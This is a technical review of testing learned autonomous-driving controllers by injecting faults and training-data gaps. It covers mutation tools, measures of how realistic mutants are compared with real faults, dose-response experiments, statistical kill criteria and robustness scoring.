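*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) tests a monitor that checks each high-level command before the car carries it out. In closed-loop highway simulations, Tsai and Hariri injected commands that made the car miss a required checkpoint, enter a forbidden zone or use up its travel budget too early. Such commands need not cause a collision, and safeguards that checked only for immediate driving dangers detected none of them. The monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects a command that would make the mission unsafe or impossible. A fallback controller then keeps the car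 in its lane and slows it down.

In the main experiment, which used a rule-based planner and 108 runs per method, the monitor raised mission success from 44% to 73%. The fallback controller stepped in during all 30 runs that still failed. Late or missing detection contributed to only nine of these failures, so a better fallback would probably help more than a better monitor.

Tsai and Hariri also ran a small pilot with a learned controller, a DQN policy already trained for highway driving, which they did not retrain. Over 36 runs per method, the number of successful missions rose from 10 (0.28) to 27 (0.75). The 95% confidence intervals were about ±0.15, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

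Its cause is less clear. They report no runs of the learned controller without injected faults, so nobody can tell how many of its 26 failures the faults caused. The controller's highway training presumably included no checkpoints or forbidden zones, so it might have missed them even without the faults. The rule-based planner with the same monitor also succeeded in 75% of its runs, which suggests that the monitor and the fallback affected the result more than the controller did. The pilot supports the claim that this monitor can help one learned controller in one simulator. It does not estimate the harm from a training gap, because the injected faults were wrong commands.

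### Choosing what to inject

The main objection to run-time injection is that the tester must already know which situation or error to inject. A team that forgot cut-ins when it recorded its training data may forget them again when it writes its tests. An experimenter who deletes situations and retrains can choose them from the dataset, but someone who tests a finished controller for real gaps is looking for situations that the dataset lacks.

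Working through a list of faults systematically does not solve this. EAST's test generator covered all 74 possible combinations of task, controller and operator in each of five rounds and obtained valid results for 63. Random selection from the permissible faults covered 59 to 63, with valid results for 53 to 59. Yet when each method was allowed 600 tests, random selection found more violations than EAST (197 against 182) and more distinct patterns of failure (39 against 27). Because EAST's operators come from published failures, neither method is likely to reveal a kind of failure that nobody has described.

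A program can generate the scenarios instead. Yuan and Kurdahi cite Scenic, a language for describing a range of traffic scenes by probabilities and constraints, and VerifAI, a tool that searches such a range for failures. For cut-ins, a tester could specify gaps of 5 to 40 metres and any closing speed up to 50 km/h, and the search might find a dangerous combination that nobody had thought of. But the search would never produce a motorcycle if the description allowed only cars. FaultGene uses a language model to write the test programs. Its developers estimate that this cuts preparation time from 12 hours to 10 minutes per type of fault, but a person still has to specify the fault, its timing and its severity.

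Situation coverage offers a better answer, because it compares the data with a list from outside the project. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) defines coverage as how fully a dataset includes the conditions, behaviours and hazards that a system may meet in its intended area of use. Its list of 95 conflict types, such as a rear-end near-collision or a car turning across another's path, comes from a large study of how people drive in ordinary traffic. A conflict type on the list that never appears in the training data is a candidate for a missing situation, and the tester can stage it for the deployed controller.

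Labelling every drive by hand would cost too much, so Yildiz and colleagues had people label a small set of scenes, each about ten seconds long. They used these to adapt a large model that interprets images and text, then used that model to label many more scenes to train SCOUT, a much smaller model. SCOUT uses features that the car's perception system has already computed, so running it on large amounts of data takes little computation.

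Relying on the perception system's features has a drawback for finding training gaps. If the system never learned to represent a certain kind of vehicle, its features may contain little information about one, and SCOUT may miss the conflict too. The selection of scenes for labelling has a similar weakness because it relies on signals such as sudden braking or a short distance to a collision. A car that fails to detect a danger may not brake, so the scene may never be labelled. Checking a sample of unselected footage by hand would show how many conflicts the automatic process misses.

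## Whether injected faults resemble real ones

Suppose a set of tests catches every controller trained on data from which an experimenter has removed the cut-ins. This is reassuring only if a controller whose developers accidentally left out cut-ins would fail in similar ways. If it failed differently, the tests could miss it.

### Cause, behaviour and frequency

An injected fault can resemble a real one in its cause, in the behaviour it produces, or in how often it occurs.

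Deleting episodes and retraining comes closest to reproducing the cause of real faults, but it is still a simplification. A team that recorded no cut-ins probably drove on quiet roads, so its data would also be short of dense traffic, lorries and late merges. The team would have chosen the network's size and training time to suit that incomplete data, whereas an experimenter who deletes 500 cut-ins usually keeps the settings that suited all 10,000 episodes.

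An injected fault can behave like a real one even if its cause is different. For example, weakening some weights in a trained controller might make it brake too late when a car cuts in, as training on too few cut-ins might. A team could use this fault to check whether its tests detect late braking, but not to decide how many cut-ins to record.

Injected faults have a realistic frequency when their mix matches the mix of faults that teams make. DeepCrime's operators come from reported faults, which is evidence that such faults occur but weaker evidence of how often, because developers are more likely to report some kinds of fault than others.

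### Coupling and behavioural similarity

Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, measured how closely mutants behave like real faults. They trained $n$ copies each of a correct network, a version with a real fault and a mutant. A test input kills a faulty or mutated copy if that copy misclassifies the input and the corresponding correct copy classifies it correctly. The killing probability $KP_X(t)$ is the share of the $n$ copies of version $X$ that input $t$ kills.

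Coupling strength measures how far the inputs that detect a mutant $M$ also detect the real fault $F$:

$$CS(M,F) = \frac{\sum_t \min\bigl(KP_M(t),\,KP_F(t)\bigr)}{\sum_t KP_M(t)}.$$

Behavioural similarity has the same numerator but also counts detections of the real fault that the mutant lacks. Ahmed and his co-authors call it intersection over union:

$$IoU(M,F) = \frac{\sum_t \min\bigl(KP_M(t),\,KP_F(t)\bigr)}{\sum_t \max\bigl(KP_M(t),\,KP_F(t)\bigr)}.$$

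Both range from 0 to 1. They apply to classifiers, but they could be adapted to controllers by treating a simulated drive as an input and a collision as a wrong answer. The killing probabilities below are invented.

| Version | Fast cut-in | Slow cut-in | Car ahead brakes | Coupling | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real gap | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | – | – |
| Cut-ins deleted, then retrained | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
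| Noise in the weights | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Very mild mutant | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

The very mild mutant reproduces little of the real gap's harm, yet it has perfect coupling because the only drive that detects it also detects the real gap. A severe real fault can also make coupling high. If every input detects the real fault in every copy, any mutant that is detected at all scores 1. Similarity is therefore a better measure of whether an injected gap does the same damage as a real one.

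### A comparison with 86 documented faults

Ahmed and colleagues took 86 faults from four public collections and trained each version five times. They generated pre-training mutants with DeepCrime and post-training mutants with DeepMutation++. They ran DeepMutation++ once with its default settings and once with settings that altered between 1% and 100% of the weights or neurons. DeepCrime produced a median of 153 mutants per fault, compared with 30 and 16 for the two DeepMutation++ runs.

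The table shows how often the pre-training mutants had the top median score when the three groups of mutants were compared on each fault.

| Collection | Origin of the faults | Faults | Pre-training highest on coupling | Pre-training highest on similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleanML | Training data | 19 | 15 | 14 |
| DeepFD | Training program | 25 | 15 | 20 |
| DeepLocalize | Training program | 18 | 8 | 13 |
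| defect4ML | Training program | 24 | 18 | 17 |
| All | | 86 | 56 (65%) | 64 (74%) |

These counts slightly overstate the advantage of pre-training injection, because ties were counted in its favour and seven faults produced scores at or near zero. The statistical tests don't depend on that rule. Pre-training mutants scored significantly higher in all four comparisons (Wilcoxon signed-rank tests on paired scores, $p < 0.001$). The effect size ranges from −1 to 1 and would be 1 if pre-training mutants scored higher on every fault. Against the default settings, it was 0.758 for coupling and 0.845 for similarity. Against the more aggressive settings, it was 0.467 and 0.623. The two DeepMutation++ runs did not differ significantly.

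Pre-training operators have a clear advantage over post-training ones, but their resemblance to real faults is modest. Most had a median coupling above 0.50, and the best reached about 0.60. Their median similarity was between about 0.15 and 0.25, while every post-training operator stayed below 0.20.

Some of the shortfall may be due to chance. Suppose a fault makes each of many images fail in 20% of retrained networks. Two independent batches of five networks with the same fault would have an expected similarity of only about 0.36, because the networks that fail on a given image vary by chance. If each image failed in 80% of networks, the expected similarity would be about 0.79. Retraining a second batch of networks with each real fault and comparing it with the first would show how high a mutant could realistically score.

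Severity may also explain part of the difference between the tools. DeepMutation++ discarded mutants that lost too much accuracy, so its mutants could hardly resemble a real fault that ruins a network. *TensorMutation* offers some evidence from 12 real faults. Mutants from its learned predictor resembled the faults significantly more than those from DeepMutation++ did ($p = 0.018$), but not significantly more than DeepCrime's mutants or random weight changes of the same size as the predicted ones. With 12 faults, the comparison could detect only a large difference, but the result leaves open the possibility that matching the amount of damage explains much of the resemblance.

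### Why the result for data faults matters most

A training gap is a fault in the data, and both kinds of injection did worse on data faults than on program faults. Coupling and similarity were lower for CleanML than for the three collections of program faults, and pre-training injection had a smaller lead. Similarity stayed below 0.4 for CleanML, whereas the best mutants for some program faults came close to 1. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that current operators cannot express how data faults arise. DeepCrime's data operators imitate these faults only in part, and changes to finished weights have no direct connection with them.

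However, none of the CleanML faults is a missing situation. Six are missing values, five are outliers, four are duplicates and four are inconsistencies, all in tables of records such as Titanic passengers or Airbnb listings. A missing value is a blank field in a record that is otherwise present, like a cut-in episode without the other car's speed. Duplicates come closest to an unrepresentative situation, because they make some records too common. DeepCrime has no operator that blanks out fields or simply repeats records, so its low scores here are unsurprising. Deleting a whole class might imitate a missing class much better, but that cannot be tested with these faults.

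Ahmed and colleagues also partly constructed the repaired versions, because CleanML supplies faulty tables and several cleaning methods but no definitive correct table. They tried every relevant method, trained the same small network on each result and treated the best-performing version as correct. If cleaning changed the network's answers only slightly, the killing probabilities would be low, and so would similarity for any mutant, as in the 20% example above.

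The only other data fault among the 86 involved wrong labels in a collection of almost two million records for detecting network attacks. Overall scores hid the problem because the classes were so unbalanced that the correct, faulty and mutated networks all had identical accuracy and loss.

The "unbalance training data" operator, which removes examples from the rarer classes, was among those most similar to real faults, a more encouraging result for experiments that inject gaps into training data. But most of the 86 faults are in the training program, so the operator probably matches them in effect but not in cause. Ahmed and colleagues leave open whether an operator must match a fault's effect or its cause to be realistic.

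### How real are the "real" faults?

Any measure of realism depends on the faults that serve as the standard. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* reports an audit of 490 faults in five collections, of which 305 were suitable for analysis. The auditors counted a fault as real only if it met four conditions:

- The faulty code matches the code in the original report.
- The repair matches the repair in that report.
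- The training data are the data that the report mentions.
- Those data are realistic, for example an established dataset rather than random numbers.

Only 47 of the 305 faults (15.4%) met all four criteria. The faulty code matched its source in 52.8% of cases, the repair matched in 72.8%, and the training data were realistic in 42.6%. Stack Overflow supplied 84% of the faults. Questions there often omit the dataset or part of the code, and researchers had filled the gaps themselves. One question concerned a network that predicted the toxicity of chemicals. The researchers trained it on the list of correct answers printed in the question, arranged in eight columns, and did not try to obtain or approximate the original dataset.

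For some DeepFD faults, the researchers cut the training data by 20% in the faulty version and restored it in the repaired one. This injected a data-removal fault into what they presented as a real program fault.

The auditors then tried to reproduce 90 faults, waiving the two conditions on training data for the 44 that concern array dimensions. They ran each version 20 times and reproduced 49 of the 90 faults (54%), 46 of them with stable results. They counted a fault that affected performance as reproduced only if the worst repaired run was at least as good as the best faulty run. This is a sensible guard against chance, but it favours severe faults. In the invented cut-in example, the gap raised the overall collision rate by only 0.6 percentage points, so a real gap of that kind might well fail the test.

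DeepCrime's operators could generate 62 of the 305 faults (20%) completely. Many faults combine several mistakes, and the operators covered 218 of the 547 individual mistakes (40%). Two collections lower these figures, one because it consists of array-dimension faults and the other because its programs don't use the software library that DeepCrime supports. Without them, the operators covered 43% of faults and 61% of mistakes. The auditors compared descriptions of faults with descriptions of operators, so the figures measure how often the causes match and don't show that the resulting networks would behave alike.

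The audit weakens the 2025 comparison, which took 67 program faults from three of the audited collections. At most 37 of those faults can have passed all four conditions, including at most two of the 25 from DeepFD. The auditors say that freely reconstructing faults is similar to manual mutation. If they are right, DeepCrime's mutants may resemble the reconstructed faults partly because researchers based both on the same published reports. The auditors also rejected CleanML because it had no pairs of faulty and correct datasets, the problem that Ahmed and colleagues later worked around. Pre-training injection may well still rank above post-training injection when tested on better data, but the exact scores are not very reliable.

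### Must a useful fault be realistic?

Mutation testers have long argued that artificial faults can be useful without looking like real ones. In 1978, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward proposed the coupling effect, the idea that tests sensitive enough to catch simple errors will also catch complex ones. Ahmed and colleagues cite later support from Java projects and Google, where tests written to kill mutants also detected real bugs. By the same argument, tests for a controller are too weak if they cannot distinguish one that brakes at half strength from a healthy one, whatever caused the weak braking.

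This is a good reason to use mutants as targets for tests, but not to treat them as substitutes for real faults. *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* scored mutants separately on how hard they were to kill and how closely they resembled real faults. The two scores were largely independent. For DeepFD, about a quarter of the mutants fell into each of the four combinations of high and low scores. MuFF searches for barely detectable mutants, so it can't be expected to find realistic ones as a by-product.

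The same study selected operator settings that often did well on both scores. On faults not used in the selection, this reduced the number of mutants from 4,939 to 2,194 and raised the share that did well on both from 22.1% to 26.6%. But it also discarded the settings that delete more than 70% of the examples in rare classes, including complete deletion. None of the faults used in the selection was a missing class, so they gave no evidence that complete deletion can be realistic. A team studying missing situations should keep those settings.

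A claim about dependability needs more than sensitive tests. Let $P(g)$ be the probability that a team leaves gap $g$ in its data and $r_g$ the resulting increase in the collision rate. If the effects of different gaps add up, the expected increase is

$$R = \sum_g P(g)\,r_g.$$

Injected faults must behave like real ones to give a good estimate of $r_g$, and must occur as often as real ones to give a good estimate of $P(g)$. Suppose that forgetting cut-ins adds 12 percentage points to the collision rate in the drives tested and forgetting roadworks adds 2. If 1% of teams forget cut-ins and 20% forget roadworks, cut-ins contribute 0.12 points to $R$ and roadworks 0.4. An experiment that gave both gaps equal weight would wrongly rank cut-ins above roadworks. Arlat and his co-authors made a similar point about hardware when they advised sampling faults from those expected in operation.

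A surviving mutant can therefore reveal a weak test even if nobody would make the mistake it contains. But tests that kill 95% of mutants may not detect 95% of real gaps, and the percentage is not an estimate of how often a controller will fail.

### The missing dataset

A collection of documented controller failures, each traced to a gap in training, would let researchers compare injected faults directly with real ones. None of the collections above provides this. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 fault types that occur in its benchmark of injected and real faults or in the output of the tools it tests. The list covers learning rates, layers and loss functions, but its only entry about data is wrong preprocessing.

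To be useful, each entry in the collection would need:

- the original training data, or at least a reliable count of each situation in it
- the controller and the program that trained it
- the failure, in a form that a simulator can replay
- the data that later filled the gap, and the controller retrained with them
- a second controller retrained with the same amount of unrelated data, to show that filling the gap was what cured the failure.

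Researchers could then delete the situation from the completed data, retrain the controller, and compare it with the original faulty one in closed-loop tests. They could test weight noise, unlearning and run-time fault injection the same way. If the retrained controller were as similar to the original as two retrainings of the original are to each other, the injected gap would have reproduced the behaviour caused by the real one.

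The repair of TaxiNet, the aircraft-taxiing network, supplied some of these pieces. But a calculation had predicted the network's failures, and nobody had traced them to a situation that the original developers had overlooked.

Public code is an unlikely source of real faults. The auditors note that developers often publish a network only once it works well, so the earlier faulty versions are missing. They recommend studies that record developers' work as it proceeds. For driving, the companies that collect the training data are better placed to gather real faults, because they can compare a controller's failure on the road with its training data. To estimate $P(g)$, the companies would also have to record the datasets they checked and found complete, since a list of failures alone cannot show how common a gap is.

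## Setting and measuring severity

A record of real training gaps would show how often teams leave them and how large they tend to be. Without one, experimenters have to choose how many cut-ins to delete from the training data, and that choice can determine the result. If they delete 50 of 500 cut-ins, the controller may drive much like one trained on the full set. If they delete all 500, it may fail so often that almost any test reveals the fault.

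Severity can mean the dose, which is how much of a situation the experimenter chose to remove or distort, or the effect, which is how much worse the controller then behaves and has to be measured.

### Measuring the dose

For a missing situation, the dose is the share of operation that the training data do not cover, $p_{\text{op}}(S)$. If cut-ins make up 5% of driving and the training data contain none, the dose is 0.05.

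For an unrepresentative situation, the simplest measure is the ratio

$$r(S) = \frac{p_{\text{train}}(S)}{p_{\text{op}}(S)}.$$

A ratio of 1 means the situation is as common in training as in operation, and a ratio above 1 means it is too common in training. Keeping 50 of the 500 cut-ins gives a ratio of about 0.10. The ratio cannot be used to compare missing situations, because it is zero for all of them, however common they are on the road.

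The number of examples matters too. A dataset ten times as large with the same ratio would contain about 500 cut-ins, which might be plenty, so experimenters should report both the ratio and the number.

Neither figure reflects variety. For that, the experimenter can divide the situation into kinds $v$, such as slow and fast cut-ins, and calculate a distance between the two distributions:

$$D(S) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v \bigl|p_{\text{train}}(v \mid S) - p_{\text{op}}(v \mid S)\bigr|.$$

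The total variation distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. If half of the cut-ins on the road are fast and all 500 in training are slow, the distance is 0.5, even though the ratio is 1. This measure doesn't account for how different the kinds of cut-in are. If training stops at a closing speed of 30 km/h, missing cut-ins at 31 km/h count the same as missing cut-ins at 60 km/h. The Wasserstein distance accounts for this difference by measuring how far, on average, examples would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

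### Why equal doses can have unequal effects

Suppose that cut-ins and following a lorry each make up 5% of driving. A controller trained without lorries may still follow one safely by treating it as a large car. Without cut-ins in its training, the controller has to brake for a car that was not in its lane a second earlier, and perhaps nothing else in its training called for that response. The dose is the same in both cases, but the remaining data make up for the missing lorries much better than for the missing cut-ins.

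The dose alone can't show how dangerous a gap is, because the time available to correct a mistake also differs between situations. A controller that reacts half a second late to a lorry 60 metres ahead can still slow down gently, but the same delay may cause a collision if a car enters the lane 10 metres ahead.

### Tracing a dose-response curve

An experimenter can measure how the effect grows by keeping 100%, 50%, 25%, 10% and 0% of the cut-ins in the training data, retraining the controller several times at each level, and running the same closed-loop tests on every version. The results below are invented. Success means keeping a safe distance throughout the drive, a stricter standard than avoiding a collision. The success rate in all other situations stays at 98%.

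| Cut-ins kept | Number | Ratio $r$ | Success in cut-ins | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 500 | 1.00 | 90% | 97.6% |
| 50% | 250 | 0.51 | 88% | 97.5% |
| 25% | 125 | 0.26 | 86% | 97.4% |
| 10% | 50 | 0.10 | 72% | 96.7% |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 40% | 95.1% |

Deleting the first 250 cut-ins lowers the success rate in cut-ins by two percentage points, and deleting the last 50 lowers it by 32. Comparing only the two ends of the curve would show that cut-ins matter, but not that 125 of them are nearly as good as 500. If the curve is roughly straight between 50 and 125, a team that wants 80% success needs about 93 cut-ins. That range is also the best place to add more doses, because the curve bends there.

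The experimenter should nest the deletions, so that the 50 remaining cut-ins are among the 125, and those are among the 250. Otherwise one dose may look better than the next only because the examples it kept were more useful. As in any deletion experiment, each retraining needs a new random selection, and each dose needs a size-matched control.

The last column of the table hides most of the damage, as the overall collision rate did in the earlier example. Before and after the complete deletion, overall success is

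$$0.05 \times 0.90 + 0.95 \times 0.98 = 0.976,$$

$$0.05 \times 0.40 + 0.95 \times 0.98 = 0.951.$$

Failures in cut-ins rise from one in ten to six in ten, but overall success falls by only 2.5 points because cut-ins occur in about 5% of drives. Testing more drives at road frequencies is an inefficient way to measure the change. A thousand such drives contain about 50 cut-ins, which would estimate the 40% success rate in cut-ins only to within about 14 points either way. Staging 500 cut-ins would narrow this to about four points. The experimenter can still calculate an overall success rate by weighting the rate in each situation by that situation's share of driving.

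### Distinguishing an effect from training noise

Retraining alone changes a controller, so a drop in success may have nothing to do with the deleted episodes. A fixed threshold, such as a 5% fall in accuracy, doesn't solve this. Jahangirova and Tonella (2019), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Mutation Operators for Deep Learning Systems*, removed increasing shares of one digit's images from MNIST and trained 25 networks at each setting. A statistical test detected the fault once 75% of those images were removed. Thresholds of 1%, 5% and 10% flagged none of the networks at that setting, and with 99% removed, the 1% threshold flagged 21 of the 25.

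Even with every image of the digit removed, the 10% threshold did not flag all the networks. Each digit accounts for about a tenth of the images, so a network that misread every example of one digit would lose only about ten points of accuracy. Low thresholds can instead cause false alarms. When Jahangirova and Tonella mislabeled 5% or 10% of one class in CIFAR-10, the 1% threshold flagged some networks although the statistical test found no difference.

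DeepCrime applies a later version of their test to its two groups of 20 networks. Humbatova and colleagues count a mutant as killed if the comparison meets two conditions:

- The difference is statistically significant, with $p < 0.05$ in a generalised linear model, which for two groups of scores works much like a t-test.
- The effect size, Cohen's $d$, is at least 0.5. Jahangirova and Tonella had required only 0.2.

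With $\bar{x}$ as a group's average score and $s$ as its standard deviation, Cohen's $d$ for two groups of equal size is

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{orig}} - \bar{x}_{\text{mut}}}{\sqrt{(s_{\text{orig}}^2 + s_{\text{mut}}^2)/2}}.$$

Suppose that the success rate averages 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.05 before the deletion, and 0.84 with a standard deviation of 0.08 after it. Then

$$d = \frac{0.90 - 0.84}{\sqrt{(0.05^2 + 0.08^2)/2}} = \frac{0.06}{0.0667} \approx 0.90.$$

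With 20 networks in each group, a t-test gives $p \approx 0.007$, so the tests kill this mutant. With five networks in each group and the same averages and spreads, $d$ would still be 0.90, but $p$ would be about 0.19 and the mutant would survive.

With one score per network and 20 networks in each group, a difference becomes significant only when $d$ reaches about 0.64, so DeepCrime's threshold of 0.5 doesn't affect the verdict. About one experiment in five would miss even a true effect size of 0.90. A surviving mutant is therefore weak evidence that a gap is harmless. When Humbatova and colleagues compared strong and weak test sets, they dealt with this problem by leaving out operators whose results had less than an 80% chance of revealing a real difference.

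$d$ also does not measure harm, because it divides the drop by the variation between networks. If both standard deviations were a tenth as large, a drop of 0.6 points would have the same $d$ as the six-point drop above. Experimenters should report the drop itself with its uncertainty, which here is six points, with a 95% confidence interval from about two to ten.

The average drop can also hide a few very poor networks. An average of 0.84 with a standard deviation of 0.08 could come from 16 networks at 0.88 and four at 0.68. A developer who trains the controller once would then have a one-in-five chance of getting one that scores 0.68, well below the average.

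### Searching for the mildest detectable fault

A fault helps to distinguish good tests from poor ones only if it is strong enough to stand out from the training noise but not so strong that almost any test detects it. DeepCrime can therefore search for the mildest setting that the tests detect.

Riccio and colleagues describe the search for the operator that removes training data. It starts at the strongest setting, which removes 99% of the data. If the tests kill that mutant, the tool tries 49.5%. If they kill that one too, the search continues in the lower half of the range, and otherwise in the upper half. It stops when the remaining range is narrow enough, which was five percentage points in DeepCrime's own experiments.

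Suppose the tests can detect a five-point drop in cut-in success on the invented curve. They detect the fault when all the cut-ins are deleted, but not when 50% or 75% are. The search then tries deleting 87.5%, 81.25% and 78.1%, and stops after the tests detect all three. The mildest detected fault leaves about 109 cut-ins in the data. The search requires 120 retrainings across six settings, plus 20 of the original controller.

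Binary search assumes that a larger dose always has a larger effect and that every verdict is correct. Near the limit of detection, the verdict is nearly random, and one wrong verdict permanently confines the search to the wrong half of the range. Repeating the search with new seeds would show how stable the result is.

DeepCrime also uses the search to score test sets. It finds the mildest setting that the training data detect and the mildest that the test set detects, then divides the test set's range of detected settings by the training data's range. In an example from Humbatova and colleagues, the training data detect the removal of 5% or more and the test set detects 25% or more. With an upper limit of 99%, the score is $0.74/0.94$, or 0.79. The score counts every percentage point of dose equally, whether or not it affects safety.

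Jahangirova and Tonella removed fixed percentages of training examples, from 5% to 100% with smaller steps above 75%, instead of running a search. The table shows the lowest percentage at which the largest test set detected the fault, and the lowest at which even small or easy test sets did.

| Network | One class: detectable | One class: trivial | All classes: detectable | All classes: trivial |
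|---|---|---|---|---|
| First MNIST network | 75% | 90% | 25% | 99% |
| Second MNIST network | 50% | 95% | 10% | 95% |
| First CIFAR-10 network | 75% | 80% | 5% | 75% |
| Second CIFAR-10 network | 75% | 85% | 50% | 90% |
| Steering network | 50% | 80% | 25% | 90% |

This is close to a dose-response experiment for training gaps, although it records two points on each curve rather than the full shape. The two CIFAR-10 networks were trained on the same photographs, yet one needed ten times as much random data removal as the other before the effect became detectable. For the classifiers, the one-class figures probably understate the severity of gaps, because the test used accuracy over all classes. Testing the depleted class alone would probably have revealed the fault with less data removed.

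The same study also duplicated training examples, up to a whole class, and never detected an effect. This is some evidence that slightly overrepresenting a situation does little harm. However, copying an episode adds no variety, so it poorly imitates recording too many similar drives.

DeepCrime's results for a steering network in a driving simulator are more worrying. Its tests detected the removal of training data at 87% of the possible settings. They never detected the operator that makes unbalanced data more unbalanced, even when it completely deleted the rarer groups of steering angles. Those groups were probably the sharper turns. The network may have generalised to them from gentler turns, or the many ordinary images may have hidden its errors. Jahangirova and Tonella compared predicted angles directly, and if DeepCrime did the same, errors on left and right turns could also have cancelled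 out. Measuring the error separately for sharp left and sharp right turns would show whether the network generalised or its errors were hidden.

### Upper limits on severity

DeepMutation limits severity by discarding mutants that misclassify more than 20% of test images. Ma and colleagues wanted the remaining mutants to behave much like the original model. Testers can lower the limit to keep only the mutants that behave most like it.

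Whether a training gap passes this check depends on the mix of tests. A classifier that misread every image of one digit and no others would pass on a balanced sample, with an error rate of about 10%. It would fail if 80% of the images were of that digit, because its error rate would rise to about 80%.

Humbatova and colleagues call a mutant trivial if, on average, at least 90% of the training inputs expose it. A controller that fails only in cut-ins cannot meet this definition if cut-ins are 5% of the training data. The 13 trivial mutants in their experiments all came from changes to the loss function or the optimiser, and none from changes to the data.

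Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SpectAcle*, set a lower limit as well, for neural controllers in closed-loop simulation. They altered one or more weights in controllers for cruise control, engine fuel, a steam condenser and a water tank. The original controllers obeyed their safety rules in all 100 tests, and the researchers kept altered versions that obeyed them in 10% to 90% of tests, which left 6,067 faulty controllers. They needed both passes and failures because their tool locates faulty weights by comparing the two.

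Equal doses had very unequal effects here too. The researchers tried up to 20 new values for each of the 200 weights in one cruise controller. For one safety rule, only 36 of the weights yielded a faulty controller within the limits.

The limits on severity would be unsuitable for studying cut-ins. If five of the 100 tests contained a cut-in, a controller that failed only those five would still pass 95% of the tests, and the lower limit would exclude it. If all 100 contained a cut-in, the same controller would fail every test, and the upper limit would exclude it. Experimenters who want to know how dangerous a gap is should keep every dose and apply such limits only when ranking tests.

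### Robustness values in closed-loop tests

Success rates and counts of violations or collisions, such as AVFI's, do not distinguish a near miss from a comfortable drive. Signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about how quantities change over time, makes this distinction by giving each drive a robustness value. The value is positive if the controller kept the rule and negative if the controller broke it, and its size shows by how much.

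Lyu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *AUTOREPAIR*, use a cruise-control rule that the distance $d(t)$ to the car ahead must always exceed 5, which the example below takes as metres. Because the rule has to hold at every moment, the worst moment determines the robustness value:

$$\rho = \min_{0 \le t \le T}\bigl(d(t) - 5\bigr).$$

Suppose a controller trained on all 500 cut-ins never comes closer than 7.2 metres in one test, which gives it a robustness value of 2.2. A controller trained on 125 cut-ins comes within 5.3 metres and scores 0.3, and one trained on none comes within 3.5 metres and scores −1.5. A success rate would count the first two as equal, although the second has lost most of its margin.

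If a rule joins two conditions with "and", the smaller of their two values counts. One *SpectAcle* rule requires the car to keep a distance of at least 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds of travel and to stay below a set speed. The smaller value may be a distance in one drive and a speed in another, so experimenters need to scale distances and speeds before averaging across drives.

Another of its rules suits cut-ins better because it measures how the controller responds. If the distance falls below a slightly larger limit, the controller has five seconds to restore it. A rule against any short gap would penalise the controller for the other driver's behaviour, since a car that cuts in can create a short gap whatever the controller does.

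Mutation testing can also define a kill by a broken safety rule instead of any change in output. In *Property-Based Mutation Testing*, which deals with conventional control software, Bartocci, Mariani and colleagues (2023) count a mutant as killed only if the original system satisfies the rule in a test and the mutant breaks it in the same test. For an automatic transmission, several tests changed the mutant's vehicle and engine speeds without pushing either over its limit. Ordinary mutation testing would count the mutant as killed, even though these tests revealed no safety violation. The definition also excludes tests that the original system fails, such as a cut-in too close for any controller to handle.

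By this definition, the controller trained on 125 cut-ins survives the test above, because its robustness of 0.3 is still positive. Reporting both the number of broken rules and the loss of robustness avoids overlooking this controller.

Robustness values don't measure harm directly either. Under the 5-metre rule, collisions at walking pace and at 50 km/h both score −5, because the distance can't fall below zero. The value also doesn't reflect how long a dangerous gap lasted. Including impact speed and duration would help. Many comfortable drives can outweigh a few collisions in an average, so it is better to report the worst few per cent of values separately.

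### Weighting by harm and exposure

To compare gaps in different situations, an experimenter has to combine the effect with how often the situation occurs and how much harm a failure does. A simple estimate of the added risk is

$$\Delta R_S = e_S \,\Delta f_S \, h_S,$$

where $e_S$ is exposure, the number of times the situation occurs per 1,000 km, $\Delta f_S$ is the increase in the probability of failure, and $h_S$ is the harm from one failure. The numbers below are invented.

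| Missing situation | Exposure per 1,000 km | Increase in failures | Harm per failure | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | 20 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 |
| Pedestrian steps out | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 20 |

The gap involving pedestrians adds twice as much risk as the one involving cut-ins, although the pedestrian situation is a hundred times rarer and the controller's performance falls much less in it. This ranking depends on the harm weights, which are partly a moral judgement. With a weight of 400 for pedestrians, the pedestrian gap would add a risk of 8 and cut-ins would rank first. An experimenter should therefore try several weights and report whether the order changes.

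The calculation requires the effect in each situation rather than the fall in overall success. The overall fall already reflects the situation's share of driving, so multiplying it by exposure would count frequency twice.

### Detectability or real gaps as the standard

Researchers who develop mutation tools mostly set severity according to how easily tests can detect the fault. DeepCrime's search and MuFF both look for a fault that good tests can only just detect. The argument for this is that extreme faults add little information. Humbatova and colleagues found that many mutants made with extreme settings, such as removing 99% of the training data, were redundant because the inputs that exposed milder mutants also exposed them. Riccio and colleagues use the strongest undetected setting, slightly below the limit of detection, as a target for new tests.

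Using the mildest detectable dose is a sensible way to improve tests, but that dose depends on the experiment as well as the controller. With 80 networks per group instead of 20, a difference becomes significant at a $d$ of about 0.31, so the mildest detectable dose would usually fall even though the controller and its training data had not changed. DeepCrime's threshold of 0.5 would limit how far it fell. More sensitive tests would also lower it. A dose chosen this way is not an estimate of how many cut-ins a careless team would leave out.

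The alternative is to match the severity of gaps found in practice. A company could compare how often each situation appears in its past datasets with how often it occurs on the road, then inject gaps of the same size. This is the right standard for estimating harm or deciding what data to record, but it requires records that researchers mostly lack. Known gaps may also be unusually severe, because a gap that never caused trouble is easy to overlook. And if every test detects the typical real gap, injecting gaps of that size won't help a team choose between tests.

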